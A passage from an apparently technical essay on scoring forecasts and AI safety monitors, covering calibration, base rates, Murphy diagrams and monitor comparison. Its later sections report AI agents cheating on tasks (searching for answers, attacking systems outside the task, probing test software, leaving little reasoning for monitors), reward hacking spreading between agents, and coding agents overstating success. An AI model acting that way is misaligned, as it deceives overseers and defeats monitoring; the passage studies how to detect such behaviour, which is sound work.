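Confidence has fallen for both correct and wrong answers. Chi-squared tests comparing the old and new rows, which assume independent answers, give 25 for correct answers and 48 for wrong ones. Values above 6 are significant at the 5% level. Answers marked 0.9 are now correct 61% of the time, while label shift predicts 50%. The model is still overconfident by 18 points on average, but the gap would have been 29 points if the likelihoods had stayed fixed.

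A test that finds no difference is weak evidence of no change if one outcome is rare in the new sample. An evaluator whose sample has only 15 wrong answers could miss quite a large change in p(f|x=0).

### Estimating a new base rate without labels

If the likelihoods are fixed, the forecasts alone reveal the new base rate. Choose a threshold, and let H and F be the hit rate and false alarm rate at that threshold on the old task. The share q of new forecasts at or above the threshold must satisfy:

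q = b′H + (1 − b′)F

b′ = (q − F) / (H − F)

In the running example, H is .557 and F is .367 at a threshold of 0.9. If 44.3% of the new reports are 0.9, the new base rate is (.443 − .367)/.190 = .40. In 2018, Zachary Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola extended this approach to any number of categories, using the table of a classifier's predictions against the true labels.

An older method, published by Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker in 2002, uses the whole forecast distribution. It starts with the old base rate, applies the prior-odds correction to every new forecast, and takes the average of the corrected forecasts as the next estimate of the base rate. It repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate settles. The forecasts must first be calibrated on the old task. The method arrives at .40 when it uses the recalibrated reports of 0.50, 0.70 and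 0.78, but it would settle at about .65 if it used the raw reports.

Both methods are imprecise when the forecasts discriminate poorly. With 1,000 ungraded answers from the new task and the original 1,000 graded ones, a 95% interval for the threshold estimate runs from about .15 to .65. The iterative method takes around 60 rounds to come within .01 of its final value, because each round closes only about 5% of the remaining distance. Grading 100 randomly chosen new answers would give the base rate to within about 10 percentage points, without any assumption about the likelihoods.

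We can sometimes tell from the forecasts, without any labels, that the label shift assumption is false. In the task-by-task check above, 43% of all the new reports were 0.3. On the old task, the model reported 0.3 for 14% of correct answers and 33% of wrong ones, so under label shift the new share would have to be between 14% and 33%. The threshold formula gives an impossible base rate of −.46. A plausible base rate would not prove that label shift holds, because with a single threshold any q between F and H gives one.

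### Two errors from pooling tasks

So far the table has described one task at a time, but evaluations often pool several. Pooling can hide miscalibration. It can also make a system seem able to recognize its own errors when it only recognizes which task it was given.

We can compare three systems on two tasks of equal size, with base rates of 0.9 and 0.4. The first system always forecasts 0.65. The second always forecasts the task's base rate. The third is the model from the running example, with fixed likelihoods.

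| System | Pooled ECE | ECE within tasks | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.65 | 0 | .25 and .25 | .50 | .50 |
| Each task's base rate | 0 | 0 and 0 | .77 | .50 |
| Running example | .12 | .16 and .29 | .62 | .62 |

The first system looks perfectly calibrated because its underconfidence on the easy task cancels its overconfidence on the hard one. The same cancellation makes the running example look better calibrated than it is. The second system has the highest pooled AUROC, although its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones within a task. The running example has a lower pooled AUROC even though its confidence does separate them.

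Meteorologists ran into the second error when they combined forecasts from places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined a planet with two islands where nobody can predict the weather. Each day's temperature and forecasts are random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +α on one island and −α on the other. For the event "temperature above zero", the usual scores showed no skill when α was 0 and increasing skill as α grew. At α = 1, the event has a probability of 0.84 on one island and 0.16 on the other, and a pooled Brier skill score would be about 0.46. The pooled reference forecast is 0.50, so any forecast that reflects the local climate is credited with skill.

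Real forecasts showed the same problem. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of US forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain or melted snow in a day. They used a measure for yes-or-no forecasts that should give random forecasts a score of 0. The forecasts scored about 0.415 when pooled over the whole country, but about 0.28 when Hamill and Juras scored areas with similar climates separately and averaged the results.

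Hamill and Juras recommend computing the skill or ROC area within each group and then averaging, weighting each group by its share of the cases. In the running example, skill is −0.55 on the easy task and −0.36 on the hard one, for an average of −0.45. The pooled skill is −0.02, which would make the reports look about as good as a constant forecast. However, scores for small groups are noisy, and a few extreme ones can dominate the average. Hamill and Juras also suggest testing the scoring method by using each group's base rate as the forecast and checking that the measured skill is zero.

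### Resolution within and between tasks

Murphy's decomposition can show how much of a system's resolution comes from telling tasks apart. Let k stand for the task, w_k for its share of the cases and b_k for its base rate. Let r_kf be the event frequency at forecast f within task k, and r_f the frequency at f over all tasks. Define:

between-task variance = Σ w_k (b_k − b)²

mixing term = Σ p(k,f)(r_kf − r_f)²

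The mixing term measures how much the same forecast means different things in different tasks. Splitting the squared distances in the same way as before gives two identities:

mean reliability error within tasks = pooled reliability error + mixing term

pooled resolution = mean resolution within tasks + between-task variance − mixing term

The between-task variance is .0625 for all three systems, because it depends only on the base rates.

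| System | Pooled reliability error | Mixing term | Reliability error within tasks | Pooled resolution | Resolution within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.65 | 0 | .0625 | .0625 | 0 | 0 |
| Each task's base rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | .0625 | 0 |
| Running example | .0179 | .0573 | .0752 | .0128 | .0076 |

Pooling can lower the reliability error but not raise it, because the mixing term is never negative. Pooling can also raise or lower the resolution. The second system's resolution of .0625 comes entirely from differences between tasks, and only the running example has any resolution within tasks.

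The usefulness of between-task resolution depends on how the system is used. A company that receives mixed questions and sends the riskier ones to a person benefits from a system that gives 0.4 to the hard type. A user who works on one type all day sees the same number every time, so it doesn't help them decide which answers to check.

### Weighting the tasks

A pooled score also depends on how many cases each task contributes. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) addresses this problem in a contest on world politics, where competitors updated their forecasts daily. Questions stayed open for days to months, so a simple average would have given the longest ones the most weight. The organisers averaged the scores within each question first, and Merkle and Hartman derived versions of Murphy's and Yates's decompositions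 that add up to this weighted score. These versions weight each case when calculating the share of cases at a forecast value and the event frequency at that value.

They warn that the pooled base rate may mean very little for a mixture of topics. For questions such as "Will candidate A or candidate B win?", the base rate depends on which candidate the evaluator lists first. They average over the possible orderings, which pushes the base rate of two-way questions towards one half. The event "this answer is correct" does not have that problem, but its pooled base rate still depends on the mix of topics.

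For AI systems, the natural weights are the shares of each task in the intended use. If an evaluator has a separate table p_k(f,x) for each task and expects task k to make up a share v_k of future cases, the expected table is:

p(f,x) = Σ v_k p_k(f,x)

This requires each task's own table to stay the same, which is easier to believe when the tasks are narrow, but it does not require label shift. It also requires enough graded cases from every task that will matter. If a benchmark has 950 easy questions and 50 hard ones but half of the future questions will be hard, those 50 answers determine half of the expected table. If 40% of them are correct, the margin of error for accuracy on the hard task is about 14 percentage points, and the estimate for each forecast value on that task rests on even fewer cases.

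## Comparing two models or two monitors

Two language models that answer the same questions usually have different base rates, because one gets more of them right. That difference alone can change their calibration scores. Two monitors that score the same transcripts don't have this problem, since they share a base rate. Even when the base rates match, one system may be better for some users and worse for others.

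### Accuracy changes the calibration score

Suppose two models report a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, and one gets 60% right while the other gets 80% right. For constant confidence q and accuracy a:

ECE = |a − q|

Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

Suppose two models report 0.9 confidence in every answer, but the weaker model is right 60% of the time and the stronger one 80%. Because both models' accuracy is below their confidence, each one's expected calibration error (ECE) is its confidence minus its accuracy. ECE is 0.30 for the weaker model and 0.10 for the stronger one, and their Brier scores are 0.33 and 0.17. The stronger model looks much better calibrated, although both models report confidence in the same way.

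The same thing happens when confidence varies. If two models have the same p(f|x) and are overconfident at every forecast value, the more accurate one has the lower ECE because mean confidence rises by less than accuracy does, as in the hard-easy effect.

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in eight pairs of open models. Three pairs consisted of a large and a small model from the same family, and the other five consisted of the same model with more and less reasoning before the answer. Each pair answered five sets of questions. Across the 40 comparisons, the correlation between the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE was −0.67 (interval −0.81 to −0.45).

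Stronger models might also be better at judging their answers, so the correlation does not prove that the better scores are an artefact. The effect also depends on overconfidence. Michael and colleagues found that models are overconfident on average. For an underconfident model with constant confidence, however, ECE is a − q, which gets worse as accuracy rises. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four of its question types. The most accurate model in that test was not the best calibrated, so accuracy can affect a comparison without determining which model scores better.

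### Three ways to control for accuracy

Yang and colleagues propose three controls, under the name ACE (accuracy-controlled evaluation):

- *Same outcomes* keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- *Reweighted outcomes* keeps every answer but changes the weights until the stronger model has the weaker one's accuracy. To bring a model from 80% to 60%, each right answer gets a weight of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2.
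- *Shared candidates* puts both models' answers in one pool and asks each model how likely every answer in the pool is to be correct.

They applied the controls to three kinds of confidence: the number the model stated, the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was true, and the agreement among ten sampled answers. This gave 40 comparisons for each kind. The table shows how often the model with the better raw ECE had the worse ECE under the control. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

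| Confidence | Same outcomes | Reweighted outcomes | Shared candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 23 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Probability of "True" | 10 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Agreement among samples | 13 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| All | 46 of 120 | 51 of 120 | 43 of 120 |

If the raw and controlled rankings were unrelated, about 60 of the 120 comparisons would reverse, so these rates are high. Some of the reversals are between models that were nearly tied. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions and required clear differences in both directions, 31 comparisons still reversed on ECE under at least one control, and 45 did on the Brier score. Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies were within 10 points.

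The controls can also give conflicting results, as they do for the stated confidence of two Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 72 billion.

| Comparison | Accuracy, small and large | ECE, small model | ECE, large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 41% and 72% | .328 | .206 |
| Same outcomes | about 60% for both | .270 | .276 |
| Reweighted outcomes | 41% for both | .328 | .400 |
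| Shared candidates | one pool of answers | .284 | .186 |

The large model wins clearly on the raw figures, ties on the questions with the same outcome, and loses clearly after reweighting. Reweighting raises its Brier score from 0.205 to 0.387 because it raises the share of mistakes from 28% to 59%, and the model's squared error is much larger on mistakes. The two scores imply that this error averages about 0.035 on right answers and 0.64 on wrong ones. An average of 0.64 is what the model would get if it gave every wrong answer 80% confidence. The large model is still better at judging a common pool of answers.

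### What reweighting assumes

Reweighting by outcome gives both models the same base rate and leaves p(f|x) unchanged. This is the label-shift calculation used earlier to predict how a model would do on harder questions, applied here to compare two models. It does not show how the large Qwen model would behave on questions hard enough to lower its accuracy to the small model's accuracy on TriviaQA, because its confidence might well drop on those questions.

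Reweighting can also penalize a model for being calibrated. The table gives the ECE of the running example's recalibrated reports and of a weaker model that is right 40% of the time and always reports 0.60.

| Common accuracy | Recalibrated running example | Always 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw) | 0 | .20 |
| 40% | .28 | .20 |
| 70% | 0 | .10 |

At a target accuracy of 40%, the ranking reverses, even though the stronger model's reports were exactly right for the answers it gave and the weaker model's reports contain no information. At 70%, the original ranking returns. Counting reversals at one target accuracy therefore overstates how often the raw ranking was wrong. Showing the reweighted scores across a range of base rates would be fairer. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it needs no reweighting.

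Keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong has a similar problem. In the Qwen comparison, this discards a third of the questions, nearly all of which only the large model got right. On the remaining questions, the large model's accuracy falls from 72% to about 60%, while the small model's rises from 41% to the same level. Neither model's reports were meant for that selection of questions.

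### The user meets the actual accuracy

Raw ECE measures whether people can take a model's stated confidence at face value, since they get its answers at its actual accuracy. A stronger model's advantage on this measure counts even if it comes from making fewer mistakes. The controlled figures are better suited to claims about self-assessment, such as the claim that reasoning before answering improves a model's ability to detect its own errors. Yang and colleagues present ACE as a supplement to raw scores.

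Neither kind of score shows which model a user should choose, because calibration scores give no credit for right answers as such. Suppose one model is right 40% of the time and reports 1 when its answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, for a perfect Brier score of 0. Another is right 90% of the time and always reports 0.9, for a Brier score of 0.09. Under the earlier scoring, with 1 point for acting on a right answer and a loss of 2 for acting on a wrong one, the first model scores 400 points over 1,000 questions and the second scores 900 − 200 = 700. The first model is better only when acting on a wrong answer loses more than 5 points.

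### When one system is better for every user

Comparing monitors is simpler in one respect, since both can score the same transcripts. The remaining question is whether one is better whatever the user's costs. DeGroot and Fienberg took their answer from the statistical theory of comparing experiments. System A is *sufficient* for system B if random changes to A's forecasts could produce forecasts that behave like B's. In symbols, there must be a set of probabilities h(g|f), for replacing A's forecast f with the forecast g, such that:

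p_B(g|x) = Σ h(g|f) p_A(f|x), for both x = 0 and x = 1

The sum runs over A's forecast values. The same h has to work for events and non-events, because whoever adds the noise does not know the outcome. Anyone with A's forecasts could then reproduce B's performance by adding the noise, so B has no advantage over A. The condition involves only p(f|x), so it does not depend on the base rate. For well-calibrated forecasters, it is the same as DeGroot and Fienberg's ranking by refinement.

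Suppose monitor 1 flags 60% of harmful transcripts and 1% of harmless ones, while monitor 2 flags 50% and 5%. If an operator kept a random 80.5% of monitor 1's flags and added flags to a random 4.2% of the transcripts it had not flagged, the resulting flags would have monitor 2's hit rate and false alarm rate. Monitor 1 is therefore sufficient for monitor 2, and no user who understands monitor 1's flags has a reason to prefer monitor 2.

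Sufficiency describes what users could achieve if they understood the flags, meaning they knew how often the event follows each forecast. The model in the running example is sufficient for a forecaster who always says 0.70, since anyone can replace every report with 0.70. But the user who lost 4 points for each wrong answer did worse taking that model's reports at face value than relying on the constant forecast.

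### Most pairs have no overall winner

Two calibrated systems can have the same Brier score and still suit different users. Suppose half of 800 answers are right. System A reports 0.7 on half the answers and 0.3 on the rest. System B reports 0.9 on 100 answers, 0.1 on another 100 and 0.5 on the other 600. Both are perfectly calibrated, with a resolution of 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.21.

| Loss for a wrong answer | Points with system A | Points with system B |
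|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 4 | 0 | 50 |

With a loss of 1.5, a user should act on answers with at least a 60% chance of being right, and A identifies many more of these than B. With a loss of 4, the user needs at least an 80% chance, and only B reports probabilities that high. Each system is better at one of these losses, so neither is sufficient for the other.

Martin Ehrendorfer and Murphy asked whether a measure of accuracy, such as the mean squared error, can show that one weather forecasting system is sufficient for another. They found that it generally cannot, unless the accuracy of the system of interest exceeds a fairly high critical value. They recommended comparing the basic characteristics of the systems' performance instead of overall scores.

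Sufficiency can still help identify what has changed between two sets of forecasts. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous, before and after seeing the output of a neural network that was about 94% accurate. One group saw the network's original, overcautious probabilities, another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its classifications. Calibration improved only in the group that saw the original probabilities, where reliability error fell by 0.020 to 0.041.

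These people might have learned which cells were hard to judge, or only to avoid extreme numbers. To cancel any general shift towards caution, the researchers recalibrated the earlier and later judgments, then compared the two distributions. For calibrated forecasts with the same base rate, one set is sufficient for another when it is more spread out, meaning that the accumulated area under its cumulative distribution is nowhere smaller. The later judgments barely met this condition, and the groups that had seen probabilities gained no more than the group that had seen classifications. The comparison was exploratory and made by eye, but it suggests that people copied the network's general caution without learning where to apply it.

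### Two monitors and the cost of a miss

Monitor 1 catches 60% of harmful transcripts with a 1% false alarm rate, while monitor 2 catches 90% with a 10% false alarm rate. Neither is sufficient for the other. Lowering monitor 2's false alarm rate to 1% would require discarding nine in ten of its flags at random, which would cut its hit rate to 9%. Raising monitor 1's hit rate to 90% would require flagging, at random, three quarters of the transcripts it passes, which would raise its false alarm rate to about 75%.

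At a base rate of 1%, 10 of 1,000 transcripts are harmful. Monitor 1 misses 4 of them and raises about 10 false alarms, while Monitor 2 misses 1 and raises 99. The table gives the total loss in units of one false alarm.

| Cost of a miss | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 109 | 100 |
| 50 | 210 | 149 | 500 |

If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, monitor 2 is better. If it is only as bad as 10, monitor 1 costs less than half as much, and monitor 2 is worse than having no monitor at all. The two are equal when:

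cost of a miss = [(difference in false alarm rates) / (difference in hit rates)] × (1 − b)/b

Here that is (0.09/0.30) × 99, or about 30 false alarms. At a base rate of 5% it would be about 6, so the ranking of the two monitors could reverse when an operator uses them on riskier traffic.

On an ROC plot, each monitor is a single point joined by straight lines to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the two monitors' lines cross. Which monitor is better therefore depends on the base rate and on how harmful misses are relative to false alarms, so no summary of the curves can rank them for every operator. Monitor 2 has the better AUROC (0.90 versus 0.795), but monitor 1 has the better Brier score (0.014 versus 0.100, counting flags as forecasts of 1 and passes as forecasts of 0). Each ranking is right for some operators. If the monitors give graded scores, the operator should choose the best threshold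 for each one before comparing them.

The operator may be able to use both monitors instead of choosing one. If their errors were independent among harmful transcripts and among harmless ones, flagging every transcript that either monitor flags would catch 96% of the harmful transcripts, with false alarms on 10.9% of the harmless ones. If a miss counts as much as 50 false alarms, the total would be about 128, lower than for either monitor alone. If a miss counts as much as 10, flagging only the transcripts that both monitors flag would give a total of about 47, slightly less than monitor 1's. Real monitors probably miss many of the same transcripts, so the gain could be much smaller. Separate tables for the two monitors don't show how often their errors overlap. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that forecaster A makes forecaster B redundant only if the chance of the event given both forecasts is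 the same as the chance given A's alone. Checking this requires both systems' forecasts on the same cases.

### Murphy diagrams

An evaluator who does not know the users' costs can plot the loss for all of them. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, call this plot a *Murphy diagram*. The horizontal axis is a decision threshold θ, and the user acts when the forecast is above it. As in the earlier scoring by thresholds, a false alarm and a miss cost θ and 1 − θ, here doubled, so a miss that costs 50 false alarms puts θ at 1/51, or about 0.02. The height of the curve is the average loss:

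loss at θ = 2θ × (false alarms / N) + 2(1 − θ) × (misses / N)

The doubling makes the area under the curve equal the Brier score. The height at θ = 0.5 is the share of cases in which the forecast was on the wrong side of 0.5. These are some points on the curves for the running example, where a false alarm means acting on a wrong answer and a miss means ignoring a right one.

| Threshold θ | First model as issued | Always 0.70 | First model recalibrated |
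|---|---|---|---|
| .40 | .28 | .24 | .24 |
| .60 | .32 | .36 | .32 |
| .75 | .32 | .35 | .32 |
| .85 | .28 | .21 | .21 |

The model's Brier score is slightly worse than the constant forecaster's, but the diagram shows that the model is better for users with thresholds between 0.50 and 0.78. It is worse for thresholds between 0.30 and 0.50 and between 0.78 and 0.90, and the two lead to the same decisions at all other thresholds. The recalibrated reports are never worse than either of the others. In general, recalibration can lower a Murphy curve but never raise it on the data used to recalibrate.

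Every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the losses at different thresholds, a result that dates to Mark Schervish's work in 1989. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives far more weight to those near 0 and 1. If one system's Murphy curve is nowhere above another's, it is at least as good on every proper score and for every user who acts on the forecasts as issued. If the curves cross, which system scores better depends on the scoring rule, and choosing a rule amounts to guessing which thresholds matter to users. For calibrated forecasts of the same events, Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the Murphy curves cross exactly as many times as the ROC curves. Without calibration the two plots can disagree, because an ROC curve does not depend on the scale of the forecasts.

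Dimitriadis and colleagues compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares over 577 days, 30% of which had a flare. Forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had a lower curve than those from a Korean system, ASSA, at every threshold, so no user had a reason to prefer ASSA to NOAA. Between ASSA and an Irish system, MCSTAT, neither had the lower curve at every threshold.

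| System | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Better of the two for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSA | .184 | .007 | .035 | Thresholds above about 0.50 |
| MCSTAT | .193 | .034 | .052 | Thresholds up to about 0.30 |

MCSTAT is the better choice for a user who wants a warning even when a flare is fairly unlikely, although its Brier score is worse. If the user recalibrates both, MCSTAT also has the better Brier score, 0.159 against 0.177, because most of its disadvantage came from miscalibration.

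A Murphy diagram can also show a weakness at one threshold that would be less visible in the total score. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) shows a spike in the loss from official day-ahead thunderstorm forecasts at a threshold of 28%. The spike matters mainly to users who act near that probability. The curves for the two monitors above cross at a threshold of about 0.03, so an evaluator would have to enlarge the left edge of the diagram to see where monitor 2 is better.

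Small differences between the curves may be due to chance. Ehm and colleagues compared two wind speed forecasts by plotting the difference between their curves, with a 95% confidence band at each threshold. Each band covers only its own threshold, so an evaluator who searches the whole diagram for a threshold where one system does better will sometimes find one by chance. It is safer to choose the range of plausible costs before looking at the curves.

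## Checking a risk monitor when the event is rare

In 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment. From March to May he had declared conditions in 18 districts favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually twice a day, and 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

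| | Tornado | No tornado | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| All | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's forecasts were still informative. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of his other forecasts. He forecast 55% of the tornadoes that occurred and raised a false alarm on 2.6% of the occasions without one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 21. His 96.6% accuracy doesn't reflect this because it comes mostly from the 2,680 occasions when he forecast no tornado and none occurred.

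Gilbert proposed leaving out the occasions with neither a tornado nor a tornado forecast. He divided the 28 hits by the remaining 123 occasions and, after adjusting for lucky hits, got 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the false alarm rate from the hit rate and got 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle got 0.142 from a formula that equals the squared correlation, or potential skill. Finley's actual skill was −0.90 if we count his forecasts as probabilities of 1 and 0. Most of the gap between his actual and potential skill comes from the yes-or-no format, since forecasts of 28% instead of yes and 0.9% instead of no would have had a skill of 0.142.

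Finley also admitted that his roughly 800 reporting stations could not cover the districts properly. Some of the 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

### One monitor at four base rates

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful transcripts and flags 1% of harmless ones. The table shows what it would do with a million transcripts.

| Base rate | Harmful | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
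|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The likelihood ratio is 90 in every row. If a developer tests on a balanced set and reports that 99% of flags are right, that figure for p(x=1|f) is correct, but only for a base rate of one half. In the last row, as with Finley's forecasts, accuracy would be higher if the monitor never flagged anything (99.99% instead of 99.0%).

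At low base rates, the number of flags also depends little on the amount of harm. From the last row to the one above it, harm increases tenfold but flags increase by only 8%, from 10,089 to 10,890.

A monitor whose flags are nearly all wrong can still be useful. In the last row's case, reviewers would read about 112 flagged transcripts for each harmful one they found, compared with 10,000 if they chose transcripts at random. They could also run a second monitor on the flagged transcripts. If it had the same error rates and the two monitors' errors were independent, 81 harmful transcripts and about 100 harmless ones would remain, so 45% of the remaining flags would be right. That share would be lower if both monitors reacted to the same features.

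To increase the share of flags that are correct, the developer should reduce false alarms first. Halving the false alarm rate would raise that share from 0.89% to 1.8%, while perfect detection would raise it only to 0.99%.

Weather forecasts of rare events look poor for the same reason. Göber, Wilson and colleagues (2003) studied eight years of UK rain forecasts in *Fairplay in the verification of operational quantitative precipitation forecasts*. A forecast of slight rain raised the odds from about 1:3 to 2:1, and a forecast of heavy rain raised them from 1:125 to 2:5. The heavy-rain forecasts were wrong more often, but they multiplied the odds by about 50 (their likelihood ratio), compared with 6 for slight rain. Brown therefore advises against comparing the share of false forecasts between places or periods with different base rates.

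Göber and colleagues recommend the *odds ratio*, which is hits times correct passes, divided by misses times false alarms. It does not depend on the base rate, but an operator still needs both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, because very different monitors can have the same odds ratio. The monitor above has an odds ratio of 891. So would a monitor that caught only 10% of harmful transcripts and had a false alarm rate of about 0.0125%. If 1 in 10,000 transcripts were harmful, about 7% of this second monitor's flags would be right, and it would miss 90 harmful transcripts per million, compared with 10 for the first.

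### What a score of 0.99 means

Graded scores need the same adjustment. If a monitor's scores are calibrated on a balanced test set, the prior-odds correction converts them to the correct probabilities for a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Score on the balanced set | Probability of harm at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 50% |

Almost every decision now depends on differences between scores very close to 1. If an operator wants to review any transcript with at least a 5% chance of being harmful, the score threshold is about 0.998. The operator can't apply that threshold if the monitor rounds to two decimal places, because every transcript with at least a 2% chance of being harmful would score 1.00.

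Small calibration errors at the top of the scale also become large in relative terms after the correction. If transcripts that score 0.99 are harmful 98% of the time in the balanced set, the corrected probability is 0.5% instead of 1.0%. The gap between 0.99 and 0.98 would be barely visible on a reliability diagram, so the evaluator should check the corrected probabilities by reviewing high-scoring transcripts from real traffic.

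### How much base rates vary

The security company Gray Swan tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives a rate of 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the rate was 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. If the monitor above caught 90% of cheating runs and flagged 1% of honest ones for both models, these would be the results:

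| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.8% | 62.8% |
| Share of flags that are right | 42% | 99% |
| Share of unflagged runs with cheating | 0.08% | 15% |

An operator would have to check every flag for Astra before acting on it. For Flash, the operator could trust the flags almost without checking them, but one in seven of the runs that passed would contain cheating.

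Gray Swan averages cheating rates over 25 scenarios. An average of 0.8% could come from a single scenario in which the model cheated in 20% of its runs, so the average may not match the rate for any particular kind of work.

The calculation also assumes label shift, but the two models may cheat in different ways. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports large differences in how models cheated on the institute's cybersecurity tests. The methods included searching the internet for the solution, attacking systems outside the task and trying to get the answer from the test software. A monitor that detects web searches well but software probing badly would have a different detection rate for each model. Claude Opus 4.7 also rarely wrote down its reasoning for the action that counted as cheating, which leaves less evidence for a monitor that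 reads reasoning. Honest runs can differ too, since one model may take unusual but permitted steps more often than another.

Base rates can vary just as much within one system. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed AI agents in networks of 256 that could see their neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, its flags would be right 99% of the time in the first group and 65% in the second. Cheating that spreads also comes in clusters. A monitor that misses the first cheat will probably miss the copies, so 50 copied cheats give less evidence about its detection rate than 50 unrelated ones.

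### What published monitor reports contain

Uber runs a monitor called ADR on its employees' coding agents. One language model screens each session, and a second investigates the suspicious ones. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests and some results from live use.

| | Harmful share | Harmful cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR-Bench, built by the ADR team | 13.9% | 28 of 42 | 0 of 260 |
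| AgentDojo, a public test | 40.9% | 38 of 38 | 3 of 55 |

Every flag the monitor raised on ADR-Bench was correct. In live use, Uber's analysts judged 34% of alerts to be true and 49% false. The other 17% were real detections of harmless activity, mostly the work of Uber's security testers. Li and colleagues note that ADR-Bench does not reproduce the real frequency of incidents, and that analysts counted cautious referrals of complicated but harmless sessions as false. Even without those differences, the benchmark's 260 harmless tasks were too few to predict the live result. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would have a 7% chance of raising no false alarms on those tasks. At more than 10,000 sessions a day, the same monitor would raise about 100 false alarms daily.

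The live figures give p(x|f) for alerts but leave out p(f), the share of sessions that led to one. Without p(f), we can't tell whether 34% amounts to three real incidents a day or 300. The figures also exclude harmful sessions that produced no alert, so the live detection rate and base rate are unknown.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, has the opposite gap. The team trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal state of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are the results for the probe they selected for further experiments.

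| Harmless prompts | False alarm rate | Harmful prompts | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding | 0.7% | Short attacks | 91% |
| Short security questions | 6.7% | Attacks placed in very long code | 97% |
| Conversations about security | 11.5% | Attacks spread over a conversation | 74% |

This is p(f|x) in unusual detail, but the main results leave out the base rate, p(x), so a reader can't work out how often a flag would be right. The overall false alarm rate also depends on the mix of harmless prompts. It would be about 0.8% if short security questions made up 1% of harmless traffic and ordinary coding the rest, and 1.9% if security questions made up 20%. Some of the rates are imprecise. The published rates for harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the test set probably had 61 conversations. In that case, the 11.5% rate is 7 out of 61, with an interval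 from about 5% to 22%.

Kramár and colleagues chose the probe's threshold by minimizing a weighted sum of error rates, in which the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as the miss rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, those weights treat an individual miss as about 1,000 times as bad as an individual false alarm, because ordinary prompts outnumber the prompts the probe should catch by about 10,000 to 1.

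False positive rates can vary widely within a single subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers had false positive rates of 1.50% on chemistry questions from a general exam set and 26.05% on those from a much harder set. An operator whose users are mostly chemists would see a rate far above 1.50%.

A third kind of monitor is a language model that judges finished transcripts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used one to look for coding agents that seriously overstated their success. The judge flagged 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce, the organisation that ran the study. These figures give p(f) on real traffic but not p(f|x). The developers spot-checked severe flags among 100 random sessions, compared the judge with a small hand-labelled set, and had a second model argue against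 each severe finding. Checks on flagged sessions can remove false alarms but cannot reveal cases the judge missed.

The judge's false alarm rate on Transluce's own sessions was probably not much above 0.1%, or it would have flagged more of them. If the rate was the same on public sessions, most of the 1.8% flagged there would be real. This argument fails if public sessions are harder to judge, which is quite possible.

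The figures from all of these monitors concern flags, not probabilities, so they do not show whether harm occurs in 80% of cases scored 0.8, in the test set or elsewhere.

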